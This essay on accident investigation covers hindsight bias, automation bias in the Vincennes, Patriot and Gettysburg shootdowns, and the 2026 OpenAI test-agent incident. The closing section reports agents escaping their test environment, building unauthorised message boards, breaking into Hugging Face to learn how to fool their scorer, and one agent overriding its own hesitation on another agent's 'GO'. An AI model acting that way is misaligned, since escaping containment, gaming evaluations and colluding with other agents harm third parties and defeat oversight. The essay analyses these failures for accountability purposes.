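In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski studied a judgment closer to the kind an investigator makes. They asked some people whether a city should pay for a precaution against a flood, and 24 per cent thought the risk high enough to justify it. They told others that the city had not paid and that a flood had followed, and 57 per cent of this group found the city negligent. Warning people about hindsight made almost no difference.

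Hindsight bias affects how foreseeable an accident seems, and a related error leads people to judge a decision by its outcome. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked American undergraduates to rate the thinking behind a series of decisions. In one case a surgeon operates on a 55-year-old man with a painful heart condition, knowing that 8 per cent of patients die from the operation. Students rated the decision higher if the man lived than if he died, although they had all the information the surgeon had. When asked, the students mostly agreed that the outcome should not count. Aiyer and colleagues repeated the first of these experiments in 2023 with 692 participants and found a larger effect than the original.

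If a hundred surgeons made this choice, about eight of their patients would die. A hospital that reviewed only deaths would examine those eight surgeons but not the other 92, who had reasoned the same way.

It isn't always a mistake to learn something from the outcome. Suppose that one decision in ten is careless, and that careless decisions lead to an accident 4 per cent of the time and careful ones 1 per cent. After an accident, the chance that the decision was careless is

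(0.1 × 0.04) / (0.1 × 0.04 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.31.

After an accident, an investigator should think it roughly three times as likely that the decision was careless, though it is still more likely than not that it was careful. Once the investigator has established exactly what the person knew and did, the outcome provides no further evidence about how careful the decision was. The students in Baron and Hershey's study already had that information, so they were not justified in letting the outcome affect their judgment.

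As with judgements about culture, the best protection against hindsight is evidence from before the accident. The people who knew about the flaw in Chernobyl's control rods had a written warning from 1983, so we can say without hindsight that they should have acted on it. It is harder to judge the operators for running the reactor at 200 megawatts, because no rule prohibited it at the time. An investigator could apply the substitution test to such a decision by describing it to experienced operators from another plant without saying how it ended.

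### Do investigators hunt for culprits?

Safety specialists often complain that investigators blame most accidents on human error and stop once they find someone to blame. Holloway and Johnson tested this claim in *On the Prevalence of Organizational Factors in Recent U.S. Transportation Accidents*, using 114 major NTSB reports from 1996 to 2004 on accidents involving aircraft, trains, road vehicles, ships, pipelines and hazardous materials. They each separately classified every cause that the NTSB had named.

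| NTSB reports that named | Holloway's count | Johnson's count |
|---|---|---|
| An individual's error among the causes | 59% | 67% |
| A company's or regulator's failing among the causes | 77% | 83% |
| Individuals but no organisation | 16 reports | 15 reports |
| Organisations but no individual | 40 reports | 33 reports |

Only about one in seven reports named individuals alone, which suggests that investigators did not usually stop at the first culprit. Holloway and Johnson counted poor maintenance as an individual failing when they could have attributed it to the company, so they may have understated the role of organisations. Aviation was the exception, with reports naming individuals slightly more often than organisations, and nine of the 30 naming only individuals.

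This is good evidence against the complaint, at least for major American transport accidents. It doesn't show that investigators had stopped looking for culprits, because a company can be one. After a coach driver fell asleep and crashed in New York State in 2002, the NTSB named the driver, a second driver who did nothing to stop him, the coach company, its holding company and the lack of seat belts. An investigator could also mention weak oversight in one sentence without finding out why it was weak, and that mention would count as much as a thorough inquiry.

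A larger study, *Human Error and Commercial Aviation Accidents* (Shappell, Detwiler and colleagues, 2006), seems to contradict theirs. It applied HFACS to 1,020 American accidents from 1990 to 2002. More than half involved a slip in basic flying skills, and 37 per cent involved a poor decision. Organisational influences appeared in at most 58 accidents, or 6 per cent.

The two studies are easier to reconcile than they look. Shappell and colleagues included only accidents in which the NTSB had found an error by the crew or a supervisor, and they told the pilots who classified the accidents not to add causes of their own. They also used the records of ordinary accidents. The United States had about 117 commercial aviation accidents a year in this period, but Holloway and Johnson's sample contains only three or four major aviation reports a year. The NTSB probably examined the company much more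 closely when it wrote a major report. None of the 1,020 accidents was classified as involving a supervisor who had left a known problem uncorrected, more likely because nobody checked than because this never happened in 13 years.

Investigators who are barred from assigning blame can still overlook organisations. Cedergren and Petersen studied 35 railway reports from the national investigation boards of three Scandinavian countries, which are independent and not allowed to assign blame. The reports focused on equipment, physical processes and what staff did, and contained much less about management or regulators. By contrast, organisations accounted for about half of all the causes that Holloway and Johnson counted in the American railway reports. The two studies counted causes differently, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Cedergren and Petersen also interviewed investigators,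 and found that people tended to look for causes in their own field.

Other Swedish evidence also suggests that when investigators stop at an individual, ordinary working conditions such as a heavy caseload matter more than a wish to punish. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel found that most of what led their 22 investigators away from the ideal resembled the causes of organisational accidents rather than flawed thinking. A survey of 108 investigators, *The context and habits of accident investigation practices*, found that they considered themselves short of staff and made too little use of existing audits and risk analyses. Views on how far the "human factor" dominates differed between investigators in healthcare, transport, nuclear power and rescue services. *A method to identify investigative blind spots (MIBS)* (Lundberg, Woltjer and Josefsson, 2022) reports that even in air traffic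 organisations with excellent safety records, investigations face the same everyday pressures as other work.

### What independence adds

An independent investigator has less reason to end an inquiry before it reaches the people in charge. For its reviews of minor incidents, the Department of Energy recommends that the chair and the trained investigator come from outside the part of the organisation under review. It also advises against putting a supervisor and a subordinate on the same team, because the subordinate might find it hard to disagree.

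But independence is of little use without access to the evidence. The IAEA's advisers were independent of the Soviet nuclear industry, yet in 1986 they largely repeated its account because they had little other evidence. Steinberg's committee, though part of the Soviet state, did better because it had the logs. The same difficulty arises when an AI company holds all the records of what its model did. An outside investigator therefore needs the legal power to demand original records and enough technical knowledge to recognise what is missing from them. Foreign analysts discovered the control rod problem because they could do the calculations themselves and noticed that the official figures were inconsistent.

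Blame-free findings can coexist with accountability if the protection covers witnesses' statements but not their conduct. A safety board can keep a driver's confidential interview from his employer while the employer uses the duty roster, the vehicle's data recorder and its own witnesses to decide whether to dismiss him. The board can also state plainly what a driver did. In the coach case, the NTSB wrote that the driver had deliberately failed to get enough rest, and his employer or a prosecutor was free to investigate that separately.

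Safety investigations and prosecutions are never completely separate. Prosecutors can use a published safety report to decide where to look, even if they can't quote it in court, and a witness who realises this may say less. Prosecutors and the safety board may also want the wreckage or the computer at the same time. Agreeing before any accident on who keeps the originals and who gets copies would prevent some disputes over evidence. It would also make records easier for later investigators to find than the reactor's logs, which were in a contaminated room at the Supreme Court.

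## What goes wrong when people supervise automated weapons?

The operators at Chernobyl needed 10 to 15 minutes to find out how many control rods were still in effect. Someone supervising an air-defence missile system may have one minute to decide whether the computer is right about an approaching aircraft, after hours of watching a screen on which nothing went wrong.

### The ironies of automation

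The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this arrangement tends to fail in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where designers automated the work because they thought people were slow and unreliable. But the designers could automate only what they could specify, so they left the operator to do the rest, including taking over when something unusual happened. Because the machine does the routine work, the operator has had little practice when the hardest cases arise.

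Skills fade when people don't use them. A practised operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a rusty one overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. Bainbridge also noted that manual operators might come in up to half an hour early to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a computer has no time to do that. The first supervisors of automated plants could draw on years of manual work, but their successors would have no such experience.

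Watching for faults is also hard. Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to something that hardly ever changes. An alarm helps, but somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers can require operators to write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. If a company installed the computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them and can at most judge whether they look acceptable.

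Operators of the most reliable systems may therefore need the most training, because they get the least practice. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator, although no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. For failures that develop within seconds, she thought only a reliable automatic response would be enough. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. That advice is hard to apply to missile defence, because the enemy's missiles will still arrive if the system isn't built.

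### How often do people accept bad advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It can lead someone to act on a wrong recommendation, or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning. Armed forces have a growing interest in how common it is. In its 2026 war with Iran, the United States reportedly used an AI system called Maven to give commanders targeting information within minutes, when it had once taken hours or days.

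Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from several countries, all 25 or younger and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, which they were told came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Each person judged ten aircraft, and the researchers measured automation bias in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide.

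| Result | Public, 2022 | Cadets, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier trials with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice when it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of all easier trials with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The second row understates the problem because it includes trials in which the AI's advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the public followed it nearly one time in five and the cadets about one time in twelve.

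The cadets were also much better at the task. The public did barely better than chance during practice, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI, so skill alone probably doesn't explain it. Training might explain it, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove this. The two groups also took the test three years apart, one before ChatGPT's release and one after.

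The last row is less reliable because it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant. Someone who was right and kept the same answer after the AI agreed may have been counted as rejecting correct advice. Four of the nine versions of the advice came from an AI, so the public should have had about 1,560 easier trials with AI advice (702 × 5 × 4/9), but the analysis covers 1,592.

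Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent of the time when it was described as still being tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, but the two advisers were wrong equally often in the experiment, so the descriptions were no guide to accuracy. Outside a laboratory, testing usually is evidence of reliability, but people who rely on a system's reputation can be badly misled when it develops a fault.

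The "AI" in this experiment was only a label on random advice, so the results are weak evidence of how people treat a machine that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate aids than with erratic ones. If a machine is wrong half the time and its supervisor follows 18 per cent of its bad advice, they will make nine errors in 100 decisions. If a better machine is wrong 1 per cent of the time and the supervisor follows 90 per cent of its bad advice, they will make about one error in 100. The second arrangement is much safer, but the supervisor adds very little to that safety because they catch only one in ten of the machine's errors.

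### The *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar, helps classify them and can guide missiles towards them. According to *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), Aegis correctly showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off. But the crew reported that it was descending towards them and mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The decision to fire came four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar.

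The captain, Will Rogers, could have held his fire, but his crew's reports suggested an attack. His ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, and he had received warnings of an assault that weekend. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the USS *Stark*.

Official investigators blamed human error, including stress and "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack interpret what they see to fit that expectation. Ding puts more weight on the design of the display. It did not show whether an aircraft's altitude was rising or falling, so operators had to work this out during a battle by subtracting readings taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on ships with earlier versions of the system, had argued without success for such an indicator in the 1970s.

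Another reconstruction suggests that the crew may have read an accurate altitude for the wrong aircraft. In this account, Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. When the crew asked about the old number, they would have received data showing the Navy aircraft's descent.

In the West Point study, Kahn and her colleagues describe the *Vincennes* as a case of algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, because the crew rejected a correct output. Neither explanation of the altitude error fits that label well, because an operator who misreads a number, or receives one for another aircraft, has not decided to distrust the machine.

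### The Patriot batteries

The Army's Patriot system shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. An operator must authorise each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless somebody stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles shot down two friendly jets and killed three airmen. In a third incident, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery and destroyed it.

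On 23 March, the computer classified the first jet, a British Tornado, as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Patriot crew believed the computer and had about one minute to decide whether to fire in self-defence. Tests had already shown that Patriot could make this mistake, but the Army had not corrected the fault or covered it in training.

Commanders responded by ordering batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so they could take a second look before anything fired. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* how this precaution failed about ten days later. Radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare to fire. But the batteries were still in automatic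 mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile searched for the nonexistent target and hit a US Navy F/A-18.

Operators could abort a Patriot missile in flight. An Army board thought the officer had enough evidence to do so and recommended a formal reprimand. Hawley considered this hindsight bias. He doubted that the crew knew for certain that they had fired at an aircraft, since their screens had shown a ballistic missile. The officer also either did not know, or forgot in the rush, that readying a launcher amounted to an order to fire. The standby rule gave him a chance to intervene only if he remembered a setting that another crew controlled.

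The Army had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked lower, in crowded skies. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the Defense Science Board counted 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days of the war and nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter. If Patriot batteries had been able to see every sortie and had mistaken only one in a thousand for a missile, they would have had 41 false alarms and at most nine real ones, so at least four in five alarms would have been false. Crews who had learned to trust the system without question had no reason to consider how often its alarms might be false.

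Hawley had warned the Army in 1992 about relying on automatic mode. But Patriot had recently gained a good reputation in the Gulf War, and the Army went on to shorten training and use less experienced crews. After the shootdowns, the general in charge of air-defence training asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", which Bainbridge's argument implies is impossible.

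The Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly pilots, but a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to ask first. Hawley thought the order effectively took Patriot out of the war, though luckily Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

### The *Gettysburg*

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. One missile hit a jet, and its two airmen ejected and survived. The other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind a second jet. The Navy released its 152-page investigation report on 4 December 2025, with many passages blacked out.

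The carrier and its escorts were defending themselves against the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group that had tried to attack Navy ships more than 200 times since October 2023. The *Gettysburg* was responsible for the strike group's air defence but had worked with the other ships on only seven of the previous 45 days, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. It had rejoined them days earlier and took no part in planning that day's air strikes on Yemen. Air Force Times quotes an official in the strike group who wished the ships had sailed together for more than two days in training, because they never had time to find out what didn't work and try something else.

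Two systems should have shown the cruiser's crew which aircraft were friendly. Link 16 is a data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) uses the same kind of transponder that failed to identify the Black Hawks over Iraq in 1994. Both had been unreliable for weeks, and the strike group had done little about the IFF faults. On the evening of the shootdown, Link 16 was down for about three hours. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the launches. A radar aircraft overhead had equipment problems.

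A new watch then took over in the cruiser's combat information centre, the room where the crew tracks and engages targets. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators didn't know IFF was malfunctioning, so returning jets appeared to them as unknown contacts. Observers on the cruiser also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The Houthis had answered the air strikes sooner than expected, so the crew was looking for missiles and identified the first jet as a missile.

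Bainbridge had advised that automatic systems should fail obviously. IFF failures can be easy to miss, because an aircraft whose reply doesn't get through looks much like an enemy that never sent one. A crew will treat the missing reply as a reason for suspicion unless they know about the fault, in which case they will treat it as weak evidence. The investigators found an "expectation and false belief" that both IFF and Link 16 were working.

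The cruiser fired both missiles between 11.25 and 11.26 p.m. GMT. At 11.25, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on what others had identified as a cruise missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who could have ordered a halt, gave no order to cease fire or break off for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that some calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. Because the launches were so close together, even a prompt order might have come too late for the first jet, but it could have helped the second and a third, which the cruiser had targeted but not fired at.

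The investigators put most of the blame on the cruiser's captain. *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that they called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They concluded that he had little idea of what was happening around him, that his team couldn't help him regain awareness, and that the information available to him, taken as a whole, did not justify firing. They also thought he could have understood and reduced the risks from the faulty equipment and the crew's lack of proficiency. In his favour, he had been surprised when commanders switched strike aircraft to defending the ships that evening, and had called his superiors to voice concern.

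They also found that people above and below him in the chain of command had missed warning signs, failed to speak up, or relied too much on the ship's technology. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three contributing factors: little integrated training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and poor cohesion across the group. It does not mention the captain or the faulty equipment. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, was more direct about his own part, writing of the strike group, "As the Fleet Commander, I failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated." He thought an accurate assessment would have led people to ask more questions and give the ships better support.

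The captain, Justin Hodges, handed over command on 30 January 2025. He had held the post since February 2023, and The Washington Times calls two years a standard tour. Several news outlets reported that the Navy had relieved him, which may suggest more than the record shows, because "relieved" is also the Navy's ordinary word for one officer taking over from another. The U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) uses it that way to describe this handover. The Navy's statement did not mention the shootdown, according to *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident Turns over Command* (2025). When the *Truman*'s captain lost his post the following month, after a collision with a merchant ship, the Navy said it had lost confidence in him.

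The public version of the investigation omits the names of the people the investigators held responsible, any punishments they received, and many of the conclusions. A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had taken action "across all the operators involved" but saw no obligation to publish the results. The Navy had also told the pilots' squadron little. Aircrew had shared accounts of the shootdown that ended up on social media, and the investigators found that they were upset because nobody seemed to be preventing a repeat or holding anyone accountable.

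### Does the Navy's approach work better?

A month before the *Gettysburg* fired, Lauren Kahn, who later led the West Point study, published a comparison of how the Army and Navy used their automated defences. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) showed that the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis could do much the same things.

| What the system does | Aegis setting | Patriot setting |
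|---|---|---|
| Shows a contact for a person to identify | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Identifies the contact itself | Identification doctrine | Automatic identification |
| Picks out threats for a person to engage | Auto SM | Semi-automatic engagement |
| Fires unless a person stops it | Auto-Special | Automatic engagement |

The Army and Navy used these settings differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and training consisted largely of rote drills. Even when operators had to approve a launch, they tended to approve whatever the system proposed. The Navy preferred to leave decisions to people. Several trained sailors helped identify each aircraft, even when Aegis could do it alone, and their manuals included warnings that equipment such as IFF might be faulty.

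Kahn and colleagues' comparison makes the Navy's approach look like the better protection against automation bias, though they did not claim it was safe and used the *Vincennes* to show that it could fail. The *Gettysburg* case weakens that impression, because its crew belonged to the more sceptical service and still relied too heavily on their equipment. Adding sailors to the decision helped little when they all saw the same faulty information, a common-cause problem that also defeated the checks at Minot.

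A 1991 Navy manual warned sailors that IFF might be broken and advised them to get as many air units as possible to look at a contact that did not reply. If time was short, however, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A sailor could therefore doubt the equipment, as the manual recommended, and still fire at a friendly aircraft. The manual was 33 years old by the time of the *Gettysburg* incident and may no longer have applied, but it shows that doubting a machine helps only if the crew has another source of information and time to use it.

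The Navy appears to have had a lower rate of friendly fire than Patriot. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents among Patriot's 12 engagements in 2003. More than 30 Navy surface ships had taken part in the recent fighting, and the Houthis had attacked over 200 times. If the ships fired in even half of those attacks, one friendly-fire incident would be about one in a hundred engagements, compared with one in four for Patriot. This comparison is very rough, since the two systems faced different threats and the Navy may not have disclosed every near miss. But one accident in more than a year of combat is weak evidence that the Navy should hand more decisions to Aegis, and stronger evidence that it should have made sure its sailors knew which instruments were working.

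### The moral crumple zone

After an accident with an automated system, the nearest human operator can take the blame for something they barely controlled, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisations behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called the operator's role a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

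The officer in the second Patriot shootdown fits this description closely. A false track, an automatic mode and a badly designed precaution together caused the missile to launch. The Army board recommended reprimanding the officer, who had failed to stop it in flight. A panel applying the substitution test might well have found that another officer with his training would have given the same order. Hawley traced the accident to the Army's decisions about training and automation over more than a decade, and the officer had little influence over them.

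The *Vincennes* fits Elish's idea less well, because the crew were blamed but the Pentagon decided against disciplining any of them. The official report refers to Captain Rogers more than 70 times in 153 pages and never mentions RCA, the company that built Aegis. Ding suggests that such omissions occur partly because serving officers usually staff these inquiries and don't want to implicate the senior officials who bought the equipment. Elish's idea applies more fully to the destroyer *John S. McCain*, which hit a tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. Federal investigators found that the destroyer's touch-screen controls had made the crew's mistakes more likely. The Navy dismissed the ship's top officers, while those responsible for the software faced no sanction.

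The captain of the *Gettysburg* received the most criticism, but he had the authority to hold fire and, according to the investigators, the means to learn about the faults beforehand. The technology was blamed too. Navy officials said that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet and that they had spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the shootdown. Wikoff's admission also goes against Elish's pattern, since he was about as far from the launch button as anyone the investigators discussed. Nobody outside the Navy can check whether the punishments followed the same pattern as the criticism. If the Navy disciplined junior operators and nobody above the captain, the case would look much more like a crumple zone.

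Taking Elish's warning seriously does not require moving all the blame to the designers. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report on autonomous weapons, comes close to doing so when it calls brittleness and opacity "upstream design problems, not operator problems". It argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. That fairly describes the *Vincennes* display, which nobody could redesign in the middle of a battle, but it is too strong for the *Gettysburg*. Faulty software explains why friendly jets could appear as unknown on many ships, but not why the sailors who took over the watch on the *Gettysburg* had never heard about the fault.

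## What caused the AI containment failures of 2026?

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had more than six weeks to act, whereas the crew of the *Gettysburg* had minutes and didn't know which of their instruments had failed. From late May 2026, several OpenAI teams noticed AI models doing things that nobody had authorised, but the work continued. In July, models under test left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI learned of this about a week later.

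The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI ran many copies of its models at once, each as an agent that could take actions on a computer as well as answer questions. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards it gives customers, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them.

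Several latent conditions preceded the incident. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that it had trained the main model, an unreleased research prototype, for persistence and for collaboration between agents. Many of the tasks were also probably impossible. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's shorter account for the public, reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident, 93 per cent were among those 198. A model trained to persist is likely to try something its designers did not intend when it is given a task it cannot do.

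### Six weeks of warnings

| Date in 2026 | What people saw or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | On-call staff traced a security alert to the test and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of a shared service, and took it offline |
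| 7 July | The cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part |

The message board began on 12 May, during a training run, when an agent used a service shared by many agents to leave a note asking for a missing file. Other agents found the note and added their own. A team noticed this in late May, but OpenAI has not said which team it was or whom the team told.

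Researchers may have had no obvious person to tell. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and it has since promised written criteria for escalating reports. Without a category, a conscientious researcher could have noted the board as a curiosity and not reported it.

A cultural explanation is also plausible. Models cheat on their tasks so often that researchers have a name for it, "reward hacking". Several OpenAI researchers told METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, that these models had tended to build unauthorised message boards since at least May (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR's 2026 report on the incident). If the researchers knew this in May or June, the case looks like the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan described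 at NASA. But they may have learned it only in late July, when everyone was going back through the records.

The alert of 27 June is the best evidence for an individual error of judgement. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. In this case, the on-call staff worked out that the activity came from ExploitGym and that agents were using a shared service both as a message board and as a way into the network, but they advised that the run did not need to stop.

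OpenAI has not published the on-call staff's reasons for their advice. One possible reason is that the alarm had an innocent explanation, since a model told to attack software will set off security alarms even when it does what its testers want. Other competent engineers might have given the same advice, in which case the on-call staff would pass Reason's substitution test. The word "advised" also suggests that the decision belonged to somebody else. The public record does not show who that was or whether they heard about the message board. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who may stop a run, which suggests that this was unclear in June, although companies often add a rule after an accident whether or not one was missing.

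By 5 July the agents had overloaded the shared service and caused an outage. Responders found that an intruder had gained administrator access to it. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, had a rebuilt version running early the next day, and told the manufacturer about the flaw. They handled the break-in quickly and competently, but the leaders in charge did not know about the message board, which their own colleagues had identified eight days earlier, or understand what the communication between agents meant. As with the correct warning from Minot's maintenance bay, the information did not reach the people who needed it.

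The rebuild wiped the message board as a side effect, but it could not remove what the model had learned. OpenAI had trained the research model in the weeks when the board and internet access were available, and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the model. The responders had repaired the service, but part of the fault lay in the model. By the end of 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, agents had regained internet access and built a new board.

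The restart on 7 July probably matters most. On 27 June somebody would have had to interrupt a run in progress, which is expensive and can look like overreaction, but after the outage the tests had already stopped and somebody had to start them again. A procedure could easily have required that, before any restart, somebody explain what the agents had been doing, much as the American military's lightning rule sets a condition for going back to work on a nuclear weapon. If OpenAI's only condition was that the service worked again, the restart met it. OpenAI now says it is clarifying who can approve a restart, but it hasn't said who approved this one or whether anyone had to.

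Commercial pressure is an obvious possible cause. OpenAI's accounts contain no sign that a deadline influenced the restart, but they include very little about how the decision was made.

### The intrusion and its discovery

METR estimated that about 1,200 agents used the new message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face's analysis found roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or one every 12 seconds.

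OpenAI and METR differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI called the search for solutions online a primary driver. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding one another. It found that they attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents expected the scorer to check whether they had found each answer in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

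Some agents refused to take part. Another wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real systems without authorisation, but it went ahead after a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A two-person rule would not have helped, because the second agent gave the permission.

No staff member made a bad decision during the intrusion, because none of them knew about it. They did not know because OpenAI had earlier chosen not to monitor these tests, even though the tests had reduced safeguards and involved models trying to break into computers. OpenAI had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and ran it on most of its internal coding work and many of its training runs.

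OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident. An alert also helps only if staff act on it. On 27 June staff had received one, understood much of it, and let the run continue.

OpenAI discovered its connection to the Hugging Face break-in partly by luck. The alert on 19 July concerned the agents' separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face. Three days earlier, OpenAI had written to Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, asking whether the break-in had affected its data. Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation and contacted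 the FBI, so it might soon have traced the attack to OpenAI anyway.

### How much do individuals explain?

The individual explanation works best for one piece of advice on one day, but it can't explain the summer's other incidents. Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that OpenAI had acknowledged dozens more incidents in which its agents took unauthorised actions across the internet. In June, for example, an agent got around restrictions on an Australian government health statistics website. The same few people on call are unlikely to have been responsible for all of these.

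The procedural explanation has better support. People in three places each had some of the information, no rule seems to have ensured that it was combined, and the tests restarted before anyone understood what had happened. OpenAI's remedies address these gaps. However, a procedure for escalating odd behaviour works only if people regard the behaviour as odd, and a team that sees models cheat every week may not regard cheating that way.

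That makes culture a likely contributor, but the evidence is much thinner. Almost everything known about how OpenAI's staff thought in May and June comes from the company, after the accident. Strauch's advice to look for decisions leads to better-supported findings. OpenAI decided to leave its reasoning monitor off these tests, to give many agents the same credentials for a shared service, and to resume on 7 July. Each decision contributed to the intrusion or let it go unnoticed, and an investigator can criticise all three without claiming to know the company's habits.

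### Who investigated, and what they could see

OpenAI ran the main investigation itself, with outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike. It published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. The same day, METR published a 91-page report by two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three had spent six days at OpenAI.

OpenAI set the scope of METR's review, which covered 26 June to 13 July and so left out the warning in late May and the discovery on 19 July. The review was limited to what the agents did, how they collaborated and reasoned, and whether they concealed anything. The alert of 27 June and the restart of 7 July fell within the dates, but METR was not asked to judge the staff's decisions, and OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies were expressly out of scope. The public therefore has only the company's account of why people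 let the tests continue.

That account also depends on which document one reads. The timeline in OpenAI's shorter account goes from 26 June straight to 4 July. Only the technical report includes the 27 June alert and the advice not to stop. But the shorter account is franker about the early signals, saying they "should have" led to an earlier response, where the technical report says "could have".

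Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, objected that a company with a great deal at stake had chosen its investigators and decided what they saw. They also pointed out that the three investigators had no access to the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the agents.

The inquiry's conclusions might have been quite different if it had ended after the two days first planned. METR first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen this way makes the intrusion look like the agents' main activity. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, regardless of what else they had done. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, said that the team's understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" as a result.

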